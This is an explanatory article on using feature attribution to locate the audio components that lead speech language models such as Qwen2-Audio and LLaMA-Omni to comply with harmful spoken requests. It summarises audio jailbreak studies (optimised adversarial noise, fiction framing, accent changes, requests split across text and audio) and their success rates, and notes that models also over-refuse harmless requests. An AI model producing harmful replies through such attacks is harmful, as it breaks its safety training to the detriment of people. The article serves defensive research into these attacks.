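# Feature attribution for locating the audio components behind harmful outputs in speech language models

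## How does a speech language model turn sound into a reply, and where can a harmful one come from?

A speech language model is a language model that takes audio, such as a spoken request, as input and replies in text or speech. Developers train these models, like text chatbots, to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material, but the training does not always work. A model sometimes complies with a spoken request that its text-only counterpart refuses when the request is written. Researchers call an input a jailbreak if it gets a model to give a reply it was trained not to give.

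Feature attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input a model's output depends on. Each part gets a score for its contribution, and together the scores form an attribution map. In audio, the parts may be moments in time, frequency bands or single cells of a time-frequency grid. Component attribution scores the internal parts of the model in the same way. The hope is that a defender who knows which part of a sound led a model to comply with a harmful request could remove that part, or protect the part of the model that reacts to it. How the scores can be interpreted depends on how the model turns sound into a reply.

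### From the microphone to the first word

One example is a three-second spoken request to Qwen2-Audio, an openly available model with 8.2 billion parameters that appears in much of the safety research. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's processing steps.

The recording begins as a waveform, a list of numbers called samples that measure air pressure over time. At 16,000 samples a second, a three-second recording contains 48,000 samples. A single sample means nothing by itself, because a vowel is a pattern across hundreds or thousands of them.

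The short-time Fourier transform cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. Each window lasts 25 milliseconds (400 samples) and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so three seconds of audio gives about 300 windows. The transform yields 201 frequencies per window, spaced 40 Hz apart, up to 8,000 Hz. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited one jailbreak on this grid of windows and frequencies in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*

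The next stage is the mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency. Its frequency channels are spaced roughly as people hear, narrow at the low end and wide at the top. Qwen2-Audio uses 128 channels. *Au-M-ol* (2026) describes a model for medical speech that follows the same steps with the 80 channels of an older encoder. This stage discards phase (the alignment of each wave within its window) and fine differences between neighbouring high frequencies.

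The audio encoder turns the grid into a sequence of vectors. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started out as the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports that this original version has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 values. A convolution first halves the number of time steps to 150, and a pooling step after the last layer halves it again, leaving 75 vectors, one for every 40 milliseconds. Between these two steps, self-attention runs in both directions, as *Voxtral* (2025) notes of the same encoder, so a vector that nominally stands for 40 milliseconds can carry information from anywhere in the clip. Whisper works on a fixed window of 30 seconds and pads shorter clips to fill it. For a full window, *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) counts 1,500 vectors inside the encoder and 750 after pooling. The figures below cover only the three seconds that hold speech.

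A projector then converts the encoder's vectors into inputs the language model can read, here 4,096 values wide. Speech features often arrive at 50 to 100 a second, according to the survey *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025). They form much longer sequences than text does, so developers usually shorten the sequence at or near this stage.

| Stage | Array for three seconds of speech | Values |
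|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 48,000 samples | 48,000 |
| Short-time Fourier transform (energies) | 201 frequencies × 300 windows | 60,300 |
| Mel spectrogram | 128 channels × 300 windows | 38,400 |
| Audio encoder, after pooling | 75 vectors × 1,280 | 96,000 |
| Projector | 75 vectors × 4,096 | 307,200 |

The language model receives these 75 vectors inside an ordinary chat prompt. *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (2025) reproduces a layout with a system instruction first, then the user's turn with the audio between start and end markers, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. At the last position in the prompt, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Each token x_t comes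 from P(x_t | x_<t, Encoder(a)), where a is the audio and x_<t the text so far. The first output token has an unusually large effect on the reply, because a reply that opens with "Sure" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "I'm sorry".

Other models follow the same outline, but the number of vectors per second varies. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) also uses 25. LLaMA-Omni2 joins encoder vectors in groups of five, leaving 10 a second, while the encoder in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces 6.25, or about 19 for the whole three-second request. At that rate each vector covers 160 milliseconds, long enough for a short syllable, so a vector's score gives little information about anything shorter. Qwen3.5-Omni also uses one component to write the reply as text and another to speak it. Some voice assistants work differently. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) distinguishes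 end-to-end models from cascaded ones, in which the language model does not handle speech directly. If the language model receives only a transcript from a speech recogniser, tone of voice and background noise can affect the reply only by changing the transcribed words.

### Safety training and refusal

After its first round of training, a language model continues any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which answer a dangerous request with a refusal. Next, they train it on pairs of replies to the same request, one that human annotators marked good and one they marked bad. Chu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation for this last step. For a good reply g and a bad reply b, the loss is −log σ(β log[P(g)/P_ref(g)] − β log[P(b)/P_ref(b)]), where P is the model's probability for a reply, P_ref is that probability before this step, σ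 is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one, with each probability measured against its starting value. Because the formula doesn't refer to harm, this step teaches the model to refuse only if the pairs include dangerous requests. It teaches the model to refuse spoken requests only if the pairs include speech, or if the encoder and projector convert a spoken request into a form close enough to the written one.

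How well refusal carries over from text to speech varies widely between models. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 246 harmful requests, both in writing and in synthetic speech. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts judged to produce a harmful reply, was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech. The gap was much larger in some models. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful replies to 9.6% of the written requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones, while Qwen2-Audio, which has a similar encoder, did so for 6.9% and 7.3%. In two-dimensional plots of the last layer's vectors, LLaMA-Omni's harmful and harmless spoken requests fell into one cluster, while its written ones separated. Qwen2-Audio's spoken requests also separated. Such plots distort distances and are weak evidence alone, but these are consistent with the attack success rates, since a model cannot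 refuse selectively if the layers that determine its reply represent harmful and harmless speech the same way.

### The same words with and without an added signal

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) give the best reason to search the audio itself for the cause of a harmful reply. They used speech synthesisers to read 246 harmful requests from eight categories in three voices, and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. The rate of harmful replies was 0% for text-only models given the written requests, and also 0% for the speech models given clean speech or speech with random noise. The team then added noise optimised for each recording to elicit a compliant answer, and the rate rose to 79.47% for Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% for LLaMA-Omni, averaged over the voices. The spoken requests were the same in every condition and random noise had no effect, so the cause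 must lie in the structure of the optimised noise.

The study names Qwen2 as its text model, but Chu and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio uses the older Qwen-7B as its language model. This slightly weakens the text comparison, because the baseline may be closely related to the language model under attack rather than identical to it.

The zeros for clean speech are the bigger problem, because other teams did not get zeros for LLaMA-Omni. Chen and colleagues played the same clean recordings of 520 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Qwen2-Audio gave a harmful reply to 0.8% of them and LLaMA-Omni to 41%.

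| Study | Harmful requests | What counts as a harmful reply | Qwen2-Audio, clean speech | LLaMA-Omni, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djanibekov and colleagues | 246 | an affirmative reply | 0% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 520 | verdict of GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 41% |
| Peng and colleagues | 246, from four benchmarks | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, scored by GPT-4o | 7.3% | 58.9% |

The studies used different requests, synthetic voices and scoring, so the table cannot show how much each difference contributes to their disagreement. The disagreement hardly matters for Qwen2-Audio, because its replies to clean speech are mostly safe in every row and an optimised signal changes that. It matters a lot for LLaMA-Omni. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, the attack raised that model's rate of harmful replies only from 41% to 61%, so many of the requests that succeeded under attack would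 probably have succeeded without it. For such a request, mapping attribution over the added noise would mean searching for the cause of a harmful reply in noise that was not needed to produce it.

### How a harmful reply is counted, and miscounted

String matching is the method that takes the least computation. To score their defences, Djanibekov and colleagues counted an output as a jailbreak if it contained a phrase of agreement such as "Sure" or "Here is" and no phrase of refusal such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A harmful reply that gave the instructions without any listed phrase would pass as safe. Gibberish also passes as safe, which the team acknowledges inflated the results of one defence. The method can also count harmless replies as jailbreaks. Asked for a book promoting illegal drugs, Qwen2-Audio agreed but then summarised *The Great Gatsby*, and the study lists this reply among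 its jailbreaks. Both models also sometimes gave the requested material and then refused, and the team counted these replies as successful jailbreaks.

A trained classifier or scoring model can instead score the reply numerically. Djanibekov and colleagues measured harm with a reward model trained on human preferences. Their interpretation of the scores is hard to follow because they describe higher scores as more toxic but treat LLaMA-Omni's averages of about −3.2 as less harmful than Qwen2-Audio's of about −3.9. A preference score also combines harm with other reasons people dislike a reply, such as unhelpfulness.

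Most recent work uses another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Peng and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human reading of 180 samples and found close agreement (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was 0.97) and 1.7% false positives. Chen and colleagues found more errors with GPT-4o-mini. One annotator, who could not see which condition a reply came from, labelled 120 replies to attacked recordings. The judge had flagged 2 of the 21 harmless replies (9.5%) and missed 13 of the 99 harmful ones (13.1%). A standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate and divides by one minus both error rates: (0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131) ≈ 0.87, so a measured 76.7% becomes about 87%. But when the team rescored a smaller set of 50 with a stricter judge, GPT-5.6-sol, the rate fell from 76% to 64%. The correction also does not transfer between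 conditions, since it turns a measured rate of 5% into a negative number.

A model can also have a low rate of harmful replies because it refuses too many requests or fails to understand them, without being any better at recognizing harm. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models and found that plain harmful speech succeeded 7.1% of the time, but the models also refused 17.1% of harmless requests. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists scores of 82.3 for the text model Qwen2-7B and 18.4 for Qwen2-Audio, and a model that misunderstands a spoken request may produce nothing usable, harmful or otherwise.

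A reply's opening can differ from its content, which complicates attribution. Researchers can easily measure how strongly the model favours refusing over complying at the first output token, using a difference in logits called the refusal margin. The *Gatsby* reply counted as compliance by this measure.

### Four sources of a harmful reply

Feng and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change the meaning of the speech, the manner of speaking, the signal or the model's internal representations. A slightly different division is more useful for finding which part of a sound is responsible: the words, the delivery, an added signal that carries no words, and a combination of sounds. The traces described below are predictions based on how the model works, and they may not appear in real maps.

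The first possible source is the wording, since a spoken request can be harmful in the same way as a written one. In tests by Feng and colleagues, framing a request as fiction raised the success rate from 7.1% to 37.6%. If the wording is responsible, high attribution scores should fall where the decisive words are spoken, and they should follow those words when another speaker says the sentence at a different pace.

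Delivery covers voice, accent, emotion and speed. Peng and colleagues found that it had little effect on average. Across the twelve models, the mean success rate stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% as they varied the speaker's gender, English accent and synthesiser, and when they used human speakers. Individual models, however, moved in opposite directions. A British accent lowered SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1% and raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to 39.8%. Feng and colleagues reached 45.8% by trying many versions of each request and counting a success if any one worked. That figure measures the worst case, and some of the versions switched language, which changes the words as well as the delivery. A voice runs through the whole utterance, so its trace should be spread thinly over the pitch and its overtones from beginning to end. Deleting a tenth of a second leaves the accent intact everywhere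 else, so a method that deletes one moment at a time could miss the cause.

An added signal, like the optimised noise in the experiment above, need not follow the patterns of speech, so it could appear in pauses between words or at frequencies where the voice has little energy. Unlike in the other cases, researchers who have both the clean and the altered recording can subtract one from the other and score only the difference.

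A harmful reply can also come from a combination of sounds, none of which is enough by itself. Chu and colleagues say Qwen2-Audio can pick a spoken command out of a clip that also contains other noises and several people talking. This ability means the reply depends on how the model relates the parts to one another. Feng and colleagues describe attacks that spread a harmful request over a dialogue between speakers or place it among harmless questions. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a related attack that splits the request between typed text and audio succeeded 88.9% of the time on average. Scores for single parts are misleading in such cases. If both parts are necessary, removing either one stops the harmful reply, so each appears to be the whole cause. If instead either part is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

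Real recordings can mix these sources. Djanibekov and colleagues ran their attacked audio through Whisper and found word error rates between 6% and 16.7%, depending on the category. Sensitive words had the most errors, and in one transcript "bomb" became "van". The published replies still address the original request, so the language model seems to have received the word in some form. A high attribution score where the word occurs could mean that the word drives the reply, or that the noise has masked whatever in the word would have triggered a refusal.

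## What question does an attribution map answer?

Masking the word "bomb" in a spoken request and rerunning the model may show that the word made a harmful reply more likely, made it less likely or had no effect. The result depends on which output the researcher measures, how much of the recording counts as the word, and what sound replaces it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure and how they turn the measurements into scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveyed a wider range of methods, including some that rely on gradients, and concluded that all of them make assumptions.

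An attribution map of a sound has no meaning until its author has chosen a target, a unit and a baseline. The target is the number whose change the map explains, the unit is the part of the sound that receives a score, and the baseline is what replaces a part treated as absent.

### The attribution target

The simplest target is the model's preference for one token, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply. Even this preference can be measured in several ways, which can disagree. Suppose a model can open only with "Sure" or "I'm", and their logits are 2 and 1, so "Sure" has a probability of 73%. Masking a word changes the logits to 3 and 5. The logit of "Sure" rises, which suggests that the word was suppressing "Sure", but its probability falls to 12%, which suggests that the word was promoting it. The measures disagree because the probability also depends on the logit of "I'm", which rose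 more.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much the choice between logit and log-probability matters in a text model that answered 120 factual questions. It used Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the real input. Ranking the prompt's tokens by their effect on each quantity gave a rank correlation of only 0.57, where 1 means the same order. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since the sum of the scores in these experiments was often off from its correct value by about half of that value or more.

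A target can also cover a whole reply. A researcher can keep the original reply and add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens when given the masked audio. In a long reply, this total mostly reflects the subject matter. If masking a noise lowers the log-probability of "Sure" by 3 and leaves the later tokens unchanged, while masking the word that names the topic lowers the log-probabilities of 40 later tokens by 0.5 each, the noise scores 3 and the topic word scores 20, although only the noise affected whether the model agreed to help.

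*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), an attribution method for speech recognition and translation, uses the shift in the model's whole probability distribution over the next token. This measure ignores the direction of the shift, so a sound that pushes the model towards refusing can get the same score as one that pushes it equally far towards complying.

Chen and colleagues used a judge's verdict on the finished reply, which is the measure closest to what a defender cares about. It takes a lot of computation, because every masked version of a recording needs a new reply and a new judgement. A yes-or-no verdict also misses smaller effects. If masking a sound takes a model from firmly refusing to barely refusing, the verdict stays the same and the sound scores zero.

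### The refusal margin

The refusal margin needs only one run of the model per masked recording and, unlike the verdict, it registers small changes. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, defined it for an input x as

G(x) = log Σ_{t∈R} exp(z_t) − log Σ_{t∈C} exp(z_t)

where R is a list of tokens that open refusals, C is a list of tokens that open compliant replies, and z_t is the logit of token t at the first position of the reply. A positive margin means that the model leans towards refusing.

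Suppose R contains two refusing openers with logits 3 and 2, and C contains one compliant opener with logit 1. The margin is log(e³ + e²) − 1 = 2.31. Masking one word of the request changes the refusal logits to 1 and 0 and the compliance logit to 2, so the margin becomes log(e¹ + e⁰) − 2 = −0.69. The word therefore contributed 2.31 − (−0.69) = 3.0 towards refusal. The margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a refusing opener to that of a compliant one, so masking the word changes the odds from about 10 to 1 for refusing to about 2 to 1 for complying.

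Researchers choose different words for the two lists. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a similar score for text models, but its refusal list includes "unable" and "won't" where Foo and Lee have "Unfortunately" and "No". Its compliance list includes "First" and "Step" where they have "Certainly" and "Yes". If masking a sound made "Unfortunately" more likely, the change would directly affect Foo and Lee's margin but not the other paper's. Foo and Lee at least fixed their lists before running any experiment, so they could not adjust them to improve a result.

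Both lists count an opening "I" as a refusal, so they would misclassify a reply such as "I can help with that". This did not happen on Qwen2.5-Omni, where all 300 refusals that Foo and Lee examined opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant replies began with "I". Other models can refuse less directly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of the ways language models refuse, includes replies that discuss the request before refusing it. If a reply opens with "Here is why this is dangerous" and then declines, the lists would count it as compliance.

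Foo and Lee also compared the sign of the margin with labels that other models assigned to the full replies. The sign and the labels agreed on 81% of 180 replies, and on 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below -3. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse left the margins near zero, and agreement on the resulting replies was only 70%. This is a problem for attribution because the most informative maskings bring a model close to switching between refusal and compliance.

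### Why comply rather than refuse?

The refusal margin is a contrastive target, meaning that attributing it explains why the model produced one output rather than another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this idea to language models, using the example prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the top score to the last word, "from", because that word rules out ungrammatical continuations. In the contrastive explanations, "dog" was the important word for why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" was the important word for why it wrote "barking" rather than "walking". *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about text classifiers, where a feature is useful for choosing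 a particular label over a particular alternative.

Yin and Neubig score a word by erasing it and measuring how much the output for the chosen token drops, minus how much the output for an alternative token, the foil, drops. If the outputs are logits and a list of openers replaces each of the two tokens, this score is the change in the refusal margin.

The question "Why did the model comply rather than refuse?" suits contrastive attribution well, because both replies are plausible continuations of the same request and a researcher knows both in advance. A map for "Sure" alone would also highlight features that indicate the speaker is using English or wants an answer, and those features support "I'm sorry" just as much. Subtracting the map for "I'm sorry" from the map for "Sure" cancels them.

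*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) adapted contrastive attribution to spectrograms and found that subtracting changes in probability can fail when the model strongly prefers one output. Suppose that "Sure", which begins a compliant answer, has a probability of 0.60 and "I'm", which begins a refusal, has 0.001. Masking a sound halves both, and the remaining probability goes to other openers. The difference between the two drops is 0.2995, almost the same as the drop of 0.30 for "Sure" alone, even though the sound did not affect the choice between complying and refusing. The paper instead used the chosen word's share of the two probabilities, p(target) / [p(target) + p(foil)]. Masking does not change this share, so the sound correctly scores zero. On English speech translated into French, maps made by subtracting probabilities correlated at 0.93 with plain, non-contrastive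 maps, while maps made from the share correlated at 0.33.

The refusal margin depends on the same ratio of probabilities, so it avoids the problem too. But a ratio doesn't show how likely either side is. If masking makes the request unintelligible and the model starts describing the noise, the margin still compares two lists of openers that the model now rarely uses. A study should therefore report the combined probability of the two lists alongside the margin.

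### Units of sound

Some researchers score each sample of the raw waveform, but removing a single sample makes no audible difference. A single cell of a mel spectrogram is not much more informative. Fucci and colleagues grouped neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, which tend to follow structures in speech such as formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. Researchers can also score frames, which are short slices of time. However, a high score for an encoder vector does not necessarily mean that its own 40 milliseconds of sound mattered, because self-attention mixes information from the whole clip.

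Phonemes and words are easier to interpret, but they require software that finds where each one starts and ends, and its errors move scores onto neighbouring words. They also require a rule for pooling the scores of the smaller units within them, and the choice of rule can change the ranking. For example, a word with ten frames that score 0.1 each ranks above a word with two frames that score 0.4 each if the scores are summed (1.0 against 0.8), but below it if they are averaged (0.1 against 0.4). Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, used the highest score instead, and analysed the same maps by word and by frequency range.

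Pooling can also understate a word's contribution when the scores come from removing one small part at a time. Listeners and models can often recognise a word that is missing a few milliseconds, so every frame of a decisive word can score close to zero even though removing the whole word would change the reply. A researcher therefore has to remove the whole word to measure its contribution.

A researcher cannot remove pitch or other paralinguistic features (properties of the voice other than the words) by blanking out a region of the spectrogram. The lowest frequency of a voice mostly lies between 80 and 350 Hz, but its overtones are spaced at intervals equal to that frequency, so the pitch is still present when that range is removed. To score pitch, the researcher has to resynthesise the sentence at another pitch while keeping the words and timing the same. Since every voiced sound has some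 pitch, the score can only compare one pitch with another.

### What stands for "absent"

Every other unit also needs a comparison, because the model has to receive something in place of the missing part. Even silence, which seems neutral, can change a model's answers. *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) added five seconds of silence to written problems that speech language models could solve without audio. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% with and without the silence, but 10.2% of its answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Synthetic noise changed 9.6%. The questions were typed, so the experiment does not measure the effect of silencing one word in a spoken request. It does show that these models respond to silence as they do to other input, so an attribution score measured against silence includes that response.

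A run of zeros in a waveform is silence, but in the normalised spectrograms that Fucci and colleagues used, zero is the average energy of the utterance, so a patch "removed" by setting it to zero becomes moderately loud. They chose zero because their models had been trained with such masking, which makes the altered input less likely to disrupt the models.

A baseline can also be a set of plausible replacements instead of a fixed value. Covert and colleagues argue for replacing the removed part with what would probably occur there given the rest of the input, and averaging over the possibilities, because only this treatment is consistent with the axioms of probability. This requires a model of what probably occurs, and it changes what a score means. If a researcher removes the vowel of "bomb" and the surrounding sounds make it obvious, the replacement restores the word and the vowel scores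 almost zero, even if the speech model relied on it in the original audio.

For an attack that adds noise to speech, the clean recording is usually the most informative baseline. Chen and colleagues removed a frequency band from only the added noise, leaving the speech in that band intact. Any change in the reply therefore came from the noise, whereas blanking the band in the whole recording would also have damaged the request. A map made with this baseline cannot attribute the reply to the words, because both recordings contain them.

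| Study | Target | Unit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fucci and colleagues | Shift in the next-token distribution | Spectrogram patches | Average energy |
| Conti and colleagues | One word's share against its alternative | Spectrogram patches | Average energy |
| Chen and colleagues | Judge's verdict | Frequency bands of the added noise | Clean recording |
| Foo and Lee | Refusal margin | Directions in the model's internal vectors | The same vector without that direction |
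| Nguyen | Logit of the next token | Text tokens | All-zero vectors |

No two rows share all three choices, so a disagreement between two of these studies need not mean that either is wrong.

### Words the model has already written

Each token of a reply becomes input for the next, so the reply so far is both something to explain and a possible explanation. Nguyen argues that this makes attribution ambiguous in a way it never was for classifiers, and proposes an "attribution contract" as a remedy. The contract states the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and the features that may receive credit. For audio, it should also state the baseline, which this list omits.

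Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If the French words stay in the input but can't receive credit, "black" receives the most. In the experiment with 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Making those words ineligible for credit also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.63. The argument does not depend on these percentages, which come from short text answers and a single attribution method and may not hold for a prompt with hundreds of audio vectors.

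If a reply has begun "Sure, here is how", that opening makes the next harmful word likely, so an attribution map for that word may give most of the credit to the opening and little to the audio. A researcher who concluded that the audio hardly mattered would be committing what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, since the audio may be the reason the model wrote "Sure".

If credit is restricted to the audio and the opening of the reply is held fixed, the map shows which sounds affect the next word given that the model has already agreed to help. A noise that caused the harmful reply by changing only the first token would score near zero. To find that noise, the researcher has to explain the first token, and the refusal margin is a suitable target. Scores assigned to the opening are still useful because they indicate how far the model continues a harmful reply because it has started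 one. A defender would have to address that tendency through training rather than by changing the audio.

For transcripts and translations, Fucci and colleagues mask the spectrogram and the earlier output tokens in separate runs and produce one map for each. In their preliminary tests, this gave more accurate maps than masking both together.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part of the audio is necessary for a harmful reply if removing it stops the reply. It is sufficient if keeping only that part preserves the reply. Masking one word and measuring the refusal margin tests necessity, and so does removing a direction from a model's internal vectors, as Foo and Lee did.

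Chen and colleagues ran both tests on each frequency band of the added noise. Their necessity score is the attack success rate with the full noise minus the rate with one band removed, so a high score means the attack needed that band. Their sufficiency score is the full-noise rate minus the rate with only that band kept, so a low score means the band was enough. For example, if an attack succeeds 80% of the time with the full noise, 10% without band A and 15% with only band A, then band A has a necessity score of 70 points and a sufficiency score of 65, which makes it necessary but far from sufficient. The real attack showed a similar pattern, in which removing a single band could almost stop the attack but no band was enough to sustain it alone.

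Sufficiency depends heavily on the baseline. If a researcher keeps one word of a request and silences the rest, the input is no longer a request, so almost no word will be enough to produce the harmful output. If the baseline is the clean recording, the request stays whole and the researcher tests only the added noise.

A defender who wants to filter the audio should therefore look for the parts that are necessary for the harmful output. These parts are necessary only for the recording and baseline tested.

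## How do the methods compute a score for each part of the sound?

Two researchers can agree on the target, the unit and the baseline and still get different scores for the same recording, because there are several ways to turn measurements into scores. A toy example makes the differences easy to see. Suppose a model's compliance score depends on two spoken words, a and b, each either present (1) or replaced by silence (0):

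f(a, b) = 4ab + a

| Recording | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 |
| Only a | 1 |
| Only b | 0 |
| Both words | 5 |

Word a alone adds 1 point and word b alone adds nothing, but having both adds another 4. The real recording contains both words, so the total to explain is 5 points.

### Slopes and removals

The gradient is the slope of the score as one part of the input changes slightly and the rest stays fixed, φ_i = ∂f/∂x_i. In the toy example, the slope is 4b + 1 for a and 4a for b, which gives 5 and 4 when both words are present. A speech language model has no formula this simple, but neural network training software can compute all the slopes at once by working backwards from the output through every layer. One forward run and one backward run give a slope for each of the 38,400 cells in the mel spectrogram of a three-second request.

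This requires the model's weights and a target that changes smoothly with the sound, such as the refusal margin. A judge's verdict on the finished reply doesn't change smoothly, because the model picks whole tokens and a tiny change in the sound usually changes none of them.

A slope measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a part of the sound that matters a great deal. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of p = 0.999 and "I'm" the remaining 0.001, the slope of p is p(1 − p) ≈ 0.001 times the slope of the difference between their logits. Every part of the sound then gets a score near zero. The refusal margin avoids this because it is a difference of log-sums of logits, but layers inside the model can still flatten out in the same way.

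Occlusion removes one part completely and measures the drop in f, φ_i = f(x) − f(x without i). Removing a lowers the toy score from 5 to 0 and removing b lowers it from 5 to 1, so the scores are again 5 and 4. They match the gradient scores because f is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. In a real network, the two methods usually give different scores.

Occlusion runs the model once for each part and once for the original recording, so 5 words take 6 runs and 300 frames take 301. It doesn't need the model's weights, and if the target is a judge's verdict, it works even on a commercial model that returns only text.

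The two scores add up to 9, although there are only 5 points to explain. Removing either word also loses the 4 points that a and b produce together, so both scores include those 4 points.

### Dividing the total

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For audio, the method starts from the baseline, adds the parts one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes when it arrives:

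φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here d is the number of parts, S is a set of parts already present, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. Word a contributes 1 if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, an average of 3. Word b contributes 0 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, an average of 2. The scores add up to 5 because in every order the contributions add up to the total change from the empty recording to the full one.

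In effect, a gets the 1 point it adds on its own, and the words share the other 4 points equally. The equal split follows from four requirements listed by Sarpong and Commey, and only Shapley values meet all of them: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.

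The exact calculation takes 2^d runs for d parts, which is 32 runs for five words and more than a million for 20 parts. Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible beyond 20 parts. A three-second request has 75 encoder vectors, so the exact calculation would take about 4 × 10²² runs. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the parts, each of which takes about 75 runs for this request, and accept some error.

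Integrated Gradients reaches the same scores in the toy by a different route. It fades all the parts in together, from the baseline x′ to the real input x, and averages each part's slope along the way:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On a waveform with silence as the baseline, the points along this path are quieter copies of the recording. In the toy example, both words have the value α at each point, so the slope for a is 4α + 1, which averages 3, and the slope for b is 4α, which averages 2. The scores add up to the total because of the chain rule. At each point, multiplying each part's slope by the change in that part and adding the results gives the change in f. Adding these changes from start to finish gives f(x) − f(x′).

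Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward run. Too few steps cause errors. For example, ten steps that use the slope at the end of each step give 3.2 and 2.2, which add up to 5.4. Comparing the sum with the known total is an easy check, and it exposed the large numerical errors in Nguyen's experiments.

The two methods don't always agree. The function a²b has the same values as ab when each word is fully present or fully absent, so a and b each get a Shapley value of ½. Integrated Gradients gives a ⅔ and b ⅓, because it also uses the function's values for half-present words. Both methods' scores also depend on the baseline. If b were an added noise instead of a word, and the baseline were the clean recording (1, 0), b would get all 4 points to be explained.

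The values 5 and 4 are more useful to a defender who plans to mute one word, because they are the drops in score that muting would cause. The Shapley value of 2 for b doesn't match the effect of any single edit, because muting b lowers the score by 4 if a is present and by 0 if a is absent. Methods that divide the total score among the parts work better when parts duplicate each other. If either word is enough by itself, so that g(a, b) = a + b − ab, the gradient and occlusion give both words zero, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each word ½.

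A researcher who suspects that two parts of the sound act together can also measure their joint effect directly. In the toy example, four runs are enough to isolate it: f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 4.

### Fitting a simple model, or searching for a mask

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes random sets of parts, records the output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. If z_i is 1 when part i is present and 0 when it is removed, LIME chooses the scores φ that minimise

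Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − φ₀ − Σ_i φ_i z_i]²

usually with a penalty that favours a few large scores over many small ones. The weight π(z) is larger for recordings closer to the original.

The weights can change LIME's scores a lot. Without the penalty, the fitted scores for the toy recording are 3 and 2 if all four versions count equally, and 3.67 and 2.67 if each missing word halves a version's weight. As the weight concentrates on the full recording, the scores approach 5 and 4. LIME can therefore approximate either a division of the total or the effect of removing each word, and a reader needs to know the weights to tell which. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of fit, but chooses the weights to produce Shapley values and forces the scores to add up to the total.

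Another approach uses an optimiser to find the mask that minimises f(masked input) + λ Σ m_i, where m_i is the fraction of part i that the mask removes and λ is the penalty for removing a part. With λ = 1, this sum for the toy recording is 5 if the mask removes nothing, 1 if it removes only a, and 2 if it removes b or both words. The best mask removes only a, so b appears irrelevant even though it is involved in 4 of the 5 points.

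Searching instead for the smallest part that preserves the score gives a different map. With the same penalty of 1 for each word kept, the best mask keeps both words. A learned mask identifies a small set of parts that is enough to stop or preserve an output, but it doesn't measure each part's separate contribution.

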